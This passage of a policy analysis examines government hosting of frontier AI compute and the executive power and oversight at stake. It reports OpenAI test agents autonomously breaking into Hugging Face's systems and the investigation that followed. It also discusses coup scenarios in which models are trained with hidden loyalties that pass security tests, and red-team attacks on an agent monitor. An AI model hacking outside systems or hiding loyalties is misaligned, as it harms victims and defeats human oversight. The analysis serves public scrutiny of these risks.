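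In both disputes the government acted as a customer or a regulator, and its power was limited. It could stop buying Claude and keep it out of military contracts. But Anthropic continued to train models and sell them to others, and in November it raised $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* ("the conflict between the Pentagon and the company that develops Claude"). If Anthropic's main clusters had been on Army bases, the government could have disrupted that business too.

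As landlord, the government could also act faster than a court. Judge Lin's first injunction came 27 days after Trump's order, and Anthropic could keep operating in the meantime because the Pentagon didn't control its computing. If the computing were on a military base, the commander could turn technicians away the same day an order was issued. Large clusters need constant repairs, so a training run might fail before a judge heard the case.

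The government might never have to carry out such a threat. Anthropic could afford to refuse Hegseth's terms, although it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. A developer with most of its chips on a base would have more to lose and might accept similar terms without a public dispute.

Hosting would have done less to solve the military's own problem. The Pentagon already had Claude running on systems that Anthropic couldn't reach, but it still depended on the company for the next version. A government that controlled the training site could delay that version but couldn't produce one without the researchers.

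The state's leverage over a developer would depend on how much of its computing the developer kept at state sites. A company with a tenth of its chips at Fort Bliss could accept losing them, but one with nine-tenths there could not. The Army would also have something to lose, because under the November request the base would rely on the tenant's power station in a blackout. Most of the added danger therefore comes from concentration. The danger would grow if one authority hosted all the leading developers, because a company in dispute with its landlord would have nowhere to move. That arrangement could also give a few officials exclusive access to the models.

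### Earlier cases of rationed technology

An ally's access may be insecure unless a law protects it, as Britain found after the Second World War. British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, New York, that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments agreed to end it. The agreement was secret, and few members of Congress knew of it when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act placed nuclear materials and their production under government ownership and severely restricted what Americans could tell any foreign country, including Britain. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958.

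An ally that relied on models at an American state site could be in a similar position, because a later Congress or president might not honour a private promise. But the government can cut off allies without hosting the models itself. The 1946 law covered the whole field, wherever the work took place, and the June export order cut off British users of two models, along with everyone else, without any chips being moved to a base. State hosting would make such a cutoff easier to enforce, especially if the government also owned the machines.

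The US government gave everyone access to the satellite navigation system GPS but kept the most accurate version for itself. The military deliberately added errors to the free civilian signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. Military receivers could correct these errors. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold.

The US military's limit on GPS accuracy was public and applied equally to all civilians, so nobody had to please an official to get a better signal. It was also only partly effective, because ground stations at known positions could measure the errors and broadcast corrections. The US Coast Guard ran such a service while the military was still degrading the signal. During the 1991 Gulf War, the military turned the errors off because many of its own troops carried civilian receivers. Europe built its own system,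 Galileo, partly to avoid depending on a foreign military's signal. If a government released weakened AI models, users might similarly look for ways around the limits, and other countries might invest in alternatives.

The Energy Department's supercomputers are the best evidence that a state can share scarce computing fairly. A 2004 law requires the department to award access to its leading research machines competitively and on merit. Scientists from universities, companies and other countries apply through a programme called INCITE for time on machines at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Outside experts judge the scientific value of each proposal, and specialists check whether its software can use the machine well. INCITE distributes about 60% of the time on these machines, and the department and the laboratories assign the rest, partly to the department's own priorities.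 Users who publish their results pay nothing.

The same department also owns supercomputers for nuclear-weapons work, which only cleared users can reach. State ownership therefore allows both open and closed access, depending on the machine's purpose and the government's rules. It is less clear whether peer review would work for frontier AI. INCITE awards computing time to several dozen projects a year, and most of the results become public. A commercial model can have hundreds of millions of users, and companies would be reluctant to show their training plans to a panel that might include competitors. Peer review might work better for a share of computing time reserved for researchers than for a company's main business.

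### When companies choose the users

Keeping frontier compute in private hands doesn't guarantee open access. In April 2026 Anthropic argued that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In September OpenAI also restricted access to the full abilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyberattack requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

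A company usually has a commercial reason to widen access, because each refusal costs it a sale. It may still refuse some users because it fears liability or wants to prevent harm. But it could also favour large customers, hold back a product from a competitor, or impose its owners' political views. The Pentagon's supporters believe Anthropic's terms impose such views. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A government can claim to act for the whole public, and it may know about threats that a company doesn't. But it also has political opponents it may want to punish, and Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

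People have better legal means to challenge a refusal by the government than one by a company. The Constitution forbids officials to punish speech and requires them to give a fair hearing before they take certain rights away. A company can turn down most customers without giving a reason, subject to its contracts and to laws on competition and discrimination. But the legal protections against government refusals help less in practice than the law suggests. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits, and nine months later it had won one and lost the other. A small firm or a foreign researcher might never get a ruling, particularly if the government kept its reasons secret.

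The clearest difference is whether users have alternatives. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms because other developers would sell to it. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, its users could switch to Anthropic's older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or to another company. An order that covers every developer, or a single authority that allocates all frontier compute, removes those choices. Competition protects users less when only a few companies have the strongest models and all of them restrict the same abilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with cyberattacks. Even then, each company can change its restrictions independently.

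That independence may be shrinking. On 26 June, the day the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown reports that the developer did this at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. An organisation left out of such a release may not know whether the company or the government excluded it, or whose decision to challenge.

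## How would state hosting enlarge executive power?

An American president can already put heavy pressure on an AI company, as happened to Anthropic in 2026, and most of the laws involved apply wherever the company keeps its chips. Hosting would add the powers of a landlord and a military commander. A president would gain far more power from a national project, but could use the powers that come with hosting quickly and without a vote in Congress.

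### Leases, gates and secrecy

The Army's programme depends on Section 2667 of Title 10. The section, published in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, limits leases to five years and requires them to let the service secretary revoke them at any time. The secretary can waive either rule by determining that doing so will promote the national defence or be in the public interest. The 25-year term in the November request relies on waiving the five-year limit. The Army apparently doesn't plan to waive the revocation rule, since it keeps the right to terminate.

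A president can dismiss the secretary of the Army, and so could probably get a lease revoked. The tenant would lose its right to use the land but keep its chips, weights and staff, and it might sue for compensation. A company worried about revocation could ask the secretary to waive that right before it signed the lease. If the secretary agreed, the contract would bind later secretaries too.

The military services must notify Congress of large leases but don't need its approval. PolicyRisk's *Real Property Transactions* summarises a neighbouring section as requiring them to report to the Armed Services Committees before granting land leases worth more than $750,000 a year.

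The services can also accept new buildings for their own use as rent. Section 2667 exempts such buildings from the committee report and from the normal rule that Congress must authorise military construction. At Fort Bliss the Army expects a share of the computing as rent, so an administration could acquire military computing that Congress never voted money for. The amount is limited, because no tenant will give up more computing than the land is worth to it. The same law also stops a service from committing to pay more than $500,000 a year to rent back what it has leased out, and that sum would buy very little frontier compute.

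A commander's authority over who enters a base is harder to challenge. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Navy could withdraw a cook's pass to the Naval Gun Factory in Washington without giving her details or a hearing. The cook, Rachel Brawner, worked at a privately run cafeteria on the site, and the Navy had decided that she didn't meet its security requirements. The majority added that the Navy couldn't have excluded her for being a Democrat or a Methodist.

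An engineer who worked for an Army tenant would be in much the same position as Brawner. If the Army cited security as its reason for excluding the engineer, the engineer would find it hard to prove a different one. The Army doesn't control entry to a company's own campus, so this power comes from having the state guard the site.

Security clearances give the executive similar discretion. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, and courts have mostly declined to review such decisions since. At an isolated site where everyone needed a clearance, this discretion would cover all the staff, not only those doing classified work.

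The president also writes the rules on classification and could widen President Obama's 2009 order without Congress, although applying it to a company's own research would probably bring a constitutional challenge. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the government order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret, but a company can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent.

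The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies equally on a base and on a private campus. It lets the president decide where scarce goods go and require companies to fill defence orders before commercial ones. A president might use it to claim computing time on a private cluster for military work. The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

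The Act doesn't authorize outright seizure. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an essay by the journalist Spencer Ackerman in Forever Wars, recounts that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952 and that Congress let the Act's provision for requisitioning property lapse a year later. Commerce Department rules also allow a company to refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic raised the question of whether a developer "supplies" a version of its model without the usual restrictions, and apparently no court has answered it.

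If a president proclaimed a war, or even a threat of war, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 would allow the government to close or take over any facility for wire communication, as long as it compensated the owner. Nobody has tested whether a data centre counts as such a facility. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Keeping the chips on private land wouldn't solve that problem, because state hosting didn't create it.

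### How a single project would concentrate power

Developers that rented neighbouring plots from the Army would still compete, but merging them into a single project would end that competition. Forethought expects this to concentrate power in several ways. The merged project would have more resources than any separate one. Fewer people could also expose its mistakes or lies, because a developer's competitors have the expertise to find them and a reason to publish them. In the June dispute over Fable 5, for example, Anthropic could point to a competitor's model for comparison, which would have been impossible under a single project.

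People outside the project would also get less use of advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell good models early and cheaply to keep their customers, but a project without rivals could withhold its best models. Forethought thinks the rest of the world would lose much more than better chatbots, since future systems may greatly increase what people can do with their lives.

A single project would probably also develop closer ties to the government. Officials will want to work with any frontier developer, but the president has limited attention and would give more of it to a single project than to each of several. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would each be less able to restrain the other.

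Forethought considers designs that could limit the damage. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The government could restrict its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. But a government can drop such rules when they become inconvenient, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably make a project obey its own checks once it became very powerful.

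Forethought concludes that centralising Western AI development is probably net bad because it would concentrate power, but it calls this very uncertain and presents the work as a rough research note. Besides its doubt about security, it concedes that regulation might fail to stop several companies racing one another, and that China might respond so slowly that a merger would lengthen the American lead and leave time for caution. It also concedes that the danger of AI escaping human control might outweigh the danger of dictatorship. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% but acknowledges that many others put it higher. It also thinks that the difference between a good and a bad version of either a single project or several matters more than the number of projects.

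Forethought argues that the government can get involved through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. This is its reply to people who think a merger is inevitable because national security will draw the government in. A lease is one such partnership. By itself, it doesn't remove competitors or cut off customers, but it does bring the tenant closer to the government.

### Three routes to a coup

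*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. It describes three routes: AI workforces loyal to a leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to advanced AI.

People who seize power have always needed others to help them. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems that obeyed only the head of state replaced soldiers, police and officials, nobody would be left to refuse. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh predicts that within 20 years AIs will make up 99% of the workforce in the military, the government and the private sector. That is one commentator's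 guess, but the danger could begin at a much lower percentage if AIs replaced the troops around the capital.

A leader could also secretly train a model to be loyal to them. A military robot running such a model might pass every security test and then take part in a coup once the army had deployed it. Anyone who controls the training could attempt this, including a company's chief executive, but Forethought thinks a single project could hide it more easily because fewer independent experts would be able to expose it. Strict security measures such as signed code and two-person approval make it harder for one employee or a foreign spy to tamper with a model, but they don't protect against the people who approve the code.

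Officials or executives with exclusive access to the strongest models could use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and hack opponents, and so gain enough power to take over. Of the dangers, this is the closest to current practice, because Anthropic and OpenAI already limit who can use their models' hacking abilities, though they do so to prevent attacks.

| Danger | Company's own campus | Leased plot on a base | National project |
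|---|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to a leader | The government needs a willing supplier, or must force one | The same, with more leverage over the tenant | The government can train the workforce itself |
| Hidden loyalty | Company leaders or a skilled insider could plant it | The same people could, though state vetting might catch an insider | Project leaders could plant it, with no rival developer to notice |
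| Exclusive access | Company leaders could hold back a model, at a commercial cost | The same, and officials also control the Army's share of the computing | A few officials could hold back every frontier model |

Control over the chips matters much more than their location. The Army's share at Fort Bliss would give officials chips, but they would still have to obtain a frontier model to run on them. The three researchers recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A government could do that while renting land to all the suppliers, but not after merging them.

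The case that AI could enable a coup consists of scenarios and arguments, and nobody has yet attempted such a coup. Replacing an army with AI would require far more than capable models, including large numbers of reliable machines and a government willing to buy them. Exclusive access to the models requires less, so a safeguard against it is needed earlier.

### The case for public ownership

Leaving frontier AI with companies doesn't remove these dangers, because a company's leaders could make models secretly loyal to them or keep the best models for themselves. Forethought, which opposes a merger, is very concerned that the leading company could pull far ahead of everyone else once AI automates AI research. That would concentrate power in a private company, and voters couldn't remove its leaders.

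Private checks on company leaders have sometimes failed. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A company can also depend so heavily on one person that its board has little choice. An elected government has to face the voters, follow a constitution and defend itself in court. It also has police and an army, so it can enforce a decision against a company worth a trillion dollars.

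Ackerman (2026) argues for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in *Zeteo*. He points to the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and still works on AI. Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, it would let regulators block a model's release only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to cause any lesser harm, which is unfair because a threshold for banning a product doesn't make smaller harms legal. But it's reasonable to object when a company drafts the rules that will govern it, especially if outsiders can't see what it is building.

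Ackerman (2026) proposes that the government take AI companies without paying for them. When he republished the column in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he called this a question of sovereignty and named the Defense Production Act as the means. He was more cautious in an earlier essay, where he conceded that the Act may not allow outright nationalisation and suggested waiting until an investment crash made the companies ask for help. The government could then impose contract prices just short of confiscation or put failing companies into receivership. The Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so a plan to pay nothing would face a serious legal challenge.

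Some people who reject Ackerman's politics also support state control. Dwarkesh thinks the government was wrong to threaten Anthropic's business, but says he would probably have refused the company's terms because a private supplier shouldn't hold a "kill switch" over systems the military relies on. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off Starlink, his satellite internet service, if Musk decided that Congress hadn't authorised a war. Altman said in early 2026 that it might be better if the government built AGI, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, though he didn't think this very likely on the current trajectory.

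Public ownership could take milder forms. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a public wealth fund. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which opposes the plan, reports that the government would receive votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered harmful. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* cites a precedent from the 1920s, when Henry Ford bid for the government's dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. Congress turned him down, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company.

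Public ownership doesn't have to mean direct presidential control. Congress gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, its own board. But that protection proved weak in spring 2025, when President Trump dismissed several directors and left the board with too few members to make major decisions.

### The case against government control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalisation and public ownership stakes. He expects officials to protect established companies from new competitors. He also expects companies to put more effort into pleasing politicians than improving their products, and the United States to lose the private investment that gives it an advantage over China. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who in the 1970s took charge of the agency that regulated American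 airline fares. Kahn concluded that the agency served the airlines so faithfully that the only remedy was to abolish it.

Thierer's last objection, about speech, bears most directly on executive power. People increasingly use AI to find information and write, so officials who influenced a model's design could influence what people read. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* similarly predicts that a public model would favour different newspapers depending on which party was in office. As evidence, Thierer cites broadcasting, where the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened the licences of stations whose coverage he disliked.

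The broadcasters in Thierer's example, however, are private companies. The official could threaten them without owning a share in them because they need a licence from his agency. An AI developer with a revocable lease on an Army base would similarly depend on official permission. Thierer's argument about speech therefore applies to hosting even where the government owns none of the chips, provided that the tenant has no good alternative site.

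Thierer's argument about innovation is weaker for frontier AI than for the wider technology industry. Few start-ups can afford a gigawatt campus, so a handful of large companies would probably dominate with or without public ownership. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations, which would require the state to restrain those companies without owning them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* agrees with Sanders that private concentration of power is the most urgent risk from AI but rejects his plan.

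Ackerman's plan would use the recent growth in presidential power against the companies, and the next president would inherit whatever powers it created. Thierer's plan doesn't have this problem. Someone who trusts neither the current administration nor the companies has reason to want them kept separate, so that each can restrain the other.

### Public stakes and private pressure in 2026

The government and AI companies are already less separate than they were. Sanders's call for public ownership drew wide coverage, including from Fortune (2026), which described several unrelated political movements with similar concerns. R Street Institute cites reports in June, including one in the Wall Street Journal, that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about giving the government shares or a cut of the profits.

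According to Reason, the administration has already converted federal grants into a stake of roughly 10% in the chip maker Intel and obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives Washington unusual power over the company's operations. R Street Institute reports that the administration used this power to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A small legal right was enough to change a company's decision, and the right to revoke a data centre's lease could have the same effect on a tenant.

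In November the administration intervened at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in frontier clusters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) quotes a defence official who said the discussions "never happened".

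The Act doesn't explicitly let a president choose a company's chief executive, but Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* explains how the government might have done so indirectly. It could have made Nvidia shift production to military projects, cutting the company's profits until the board gave in. A tenant on a base would have to worry about the same kind of pressure.

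Nobody disputes that Trump himself pressured Nvidia. He confirmed that he had called into a board meeting, and said he had "convinced them" to bring Huang back. The directors may have wanted Huang anyway, so his claim doesn't prove that the call changed their decision. But he was able to make the call without owning a share in Nvidia, hosting its chips or invoking any law. A president already has a lot of informal influence over the leading AI companies, and hosting would probably add less to it than a comparison of legal powers suggests.

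### A leased site and a national project

Under a private lease, a president could stop work at a site but couldn't direct it. The tenant would still hire the researchers, choose what to train and hold the weights. Closing the site wouldn't give someone planning a coup the working model they need. In a national project, the president would appoint the people in charge, and through them decide what the models did and who could use them.

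The power to stop work becomes more dangerous if the government hosts several developers. A president with a close ally at one company could revoke its competitors' leases, leaving the ally with the only frontier model. That could produce exclusive access without a national project, but only if the competitors had nowhere else to train. Developers' main clusters are now on private land.

Physical possession could also give a president an advantage during a legal dispute. Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June. If a president tried to seize chips on a base, soldiers would already control the roads and gates while the courts considered the case. The plan in Ackerman's earlier essay relies on this advantage. The military would have operational control of the data centres, and the owners would have to fight to reverse a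 takeover that had already happened.

Eight weeks could be long enough for an administration to copy a model or use it in secret. To seize a private campus, a president would first have to send people there, and the owner might have time to shut the machines down or go to court. Soldiers who occupied a building might still be unable to run the model for the whole eight weeks if the tenant kept the encryption keys elsewhere and its engineers refused to help.

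## What could outsiders still check?

Courts, legislators and voters can respond to the misuse of a compute cluster, or to a dangerous accident at one, only if they find out about it. No American regulator routinely inspects frontier developers, so in late 2026 the public depends on six groups for this information. A state-secured site could obstruct these groups by posting guards at the gate, requiring everyone inside to hold a clearance, or classifying the work.

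| Who checks | What they need | Guards at the gate | Clearances for everyone | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Models, records, staff to interview, the right to publish | The base must admit them | Most would have to apply first | Officials decide what they may publish |
| State regulators and attorneys general | Reports, documents, sometimes an audit | Harder to inspect the building | Auditors need clearances too | Federal secrecy rules override state ones |
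| Congress | Documents, witnesses, expert staff | Little effect | Members need no clearance, but their staff do | Closed hearings, mostly before a few committees |
| Courts | Evidence, and someone entitled to sue | Little effect | Lawyers may need clearances | The government can withhold evidence |
| Journalists | Sources and public records | Less to see | Sources risk their clearances | Sources risk prison |
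| Employees who report wrongdoing | Someone to tell, and protection from dismissal | Little effect | Losing a clearance can mean losing the job | They may tell only people cleared to hear it |

A commercial tenant at Fort Bliss would operate behind guarded gates, but outside the Army's share, its staff probably wouldn't need clearances and its work probably wouldn't be classified. Everyone inside an isolated SL5 site would need to be vetted, whoever owned the site. Classification would make outside checks hardest, and it is most likely where the government owns the chips.

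Government ownership would help outsiders in one respect, because the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency but not from a private company. If the Energy Department owned a cluster, a journalist could ask for its accident reports. The department could still withhold classified information and trade secrets, which would make up much of what an AI site produces.

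### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely on their own. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

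OpenAI then asked two nonprofits, METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how people could lose control of AI, for an outside assessment. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators took no payment and agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how serious the security breach was.

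OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' raw reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes a thorough investigation needs more than this, and wants investigators to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents.

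The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the three back twice, for six days in all. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by looking for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. They revised much of their report after each return visit.

There was still far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and the three acknowledged that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

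OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except its scope and terms, and it removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. The three wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had taken out nothing important to their conclusions. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains.

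### The same investigation at a classified site

If the agents had been running at a classified government site, Hugging Face would still have noticed the attack, because it happened on Hugging Face's servers. But officials could have classified where the agents came from, and the company might never have learned who was responsible.

The three researchers would then have needed clearances. They published 28 days after agreeing the terms, but a Top Secret clearance usually takes months, and non-citizens normally can't get one. The government could have sent people who already had clearances, though probably few of them know as much about AI agents. The analysis would also have been slower. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits over the six days, and on a classified network, officials would first have had to approve the model and find chips to run it.

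Publication would have been the hardest step. People who receive access to classified information sign an agreement that lets the government review what they later write about it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government didn't claim that the book contained secrets. OpenAI let its visitors say whether it had removed anything important, but officials could forbid even that statement.

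Strong security without classification would have blocked much less. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), at about four bytes each, they would total 26 gigabytes. At one megabit per second, the rate used earlier to illustrate SL5's cap on outgoing data, sending them out of the enclave would take about two and a half days, whereas sending the weights would take months. A developer could therefore send the transcripts to an office where evaluators worked and keep the weights inside, provided it checked the files for hidden data.

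A lease at Fort Bliss would have changed almost nothing for the three, because they worked from records and interviews on OpenAI's premises and did not need to visit the chips.

### What became of the September pledges

After the incident, the leading developers promised outsiders much more access. On 12 September Dario Amodei said Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord is voluntary and includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

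The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

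Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

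OpenAI's programme, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more limited. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI said that nobody has set standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

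*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's six weeks of access won't be comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, so Wijk and colleagues could have published very little under Transluce's terms.

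Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company shouldn't have the final say over an investigation of itself. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's pilots but points out that none of them checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessment inside the companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to that than OpenAI's pilots are.

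Outside reviews have nevertheless produced public results. According to METR, in an October exercise one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses. In November, METR published a review of what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating research.

The pledges haven't made it safe for employees to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* recognises employees' right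 to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general, but that right doesn't cover talking to outside evaluators.

An employee who disclosed information from a classified site would face much greater risks. The employee could take classified information to an inspector general or one of the congressional intelligence committees, but giving it to a journalist or to an evaluator without a clearance could be a crime. The Espionage Act makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

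### State law on federal land

Several US states now regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework under that law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

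These duties fall on the company, wherever it keeps its chips. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature first passed it, covered models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer that sells its model in New York therefore can't avoid the act by training in Utah, and it makes little difference if the Utah site is on Army land. Illinois's SB 315 can apply in the same way, to the extent that its duties fall on developers rather than buildings. The Supreme Court has given states considerable room to pass laws that affect businesses elsewhere. In 2023 it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states.

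None of the sites on offer from the Army is in New York or Illinois. Only one, Sierra Army Depot, is in California.

Rules about the site itself, such as building permits, fire codes and an inspector's right of entry, are easier to escape. Some bases are "federal enclaves", where the state has given up its jurisdiction to the federal government. State laws passed after the transfer generally don't apply there unless Congress allows it. Jurisdiction varies between bases and even between plots on the same base. If Sierra's plot were an enclave, a new California law letting inspectors enter AI data centres probably wouldn't apply there, but the tenant would still have to publish its safety framework.

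Employees who report risks could also lose some legal protection. SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain staff who report catastrophic risks, but courts have often dismissed claims under newer state employment laws from people who worked on federal enclaves. An engineer on an enclave might therefore be unable to rely on SB 53, even if a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco could.

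Government ownership would weaken state law further. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a case about a uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court explained that states can't directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work unless Congress clearly authorises it. The rule holds even if a private contractor runs the facility.

The federal government can also limit reporting under state law without owning or hosting the compute. California's SB 53 lets a developer remove information from its published documents to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the developer's contract with a federal agency. An agency could therefore try to block a report with a secrecy clause in a lease or an ordinary purchase contract.

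State attorneys general provide a separate check on OpenAI. California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed it to restructure in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, considers the most important one to be the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI would remain subject to the concessions and the suit even if it moved all its chips to a base. But if the evidence were classified, the federal government could ask the court to exclude it.

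### How secret programmes have escaped scrutiny

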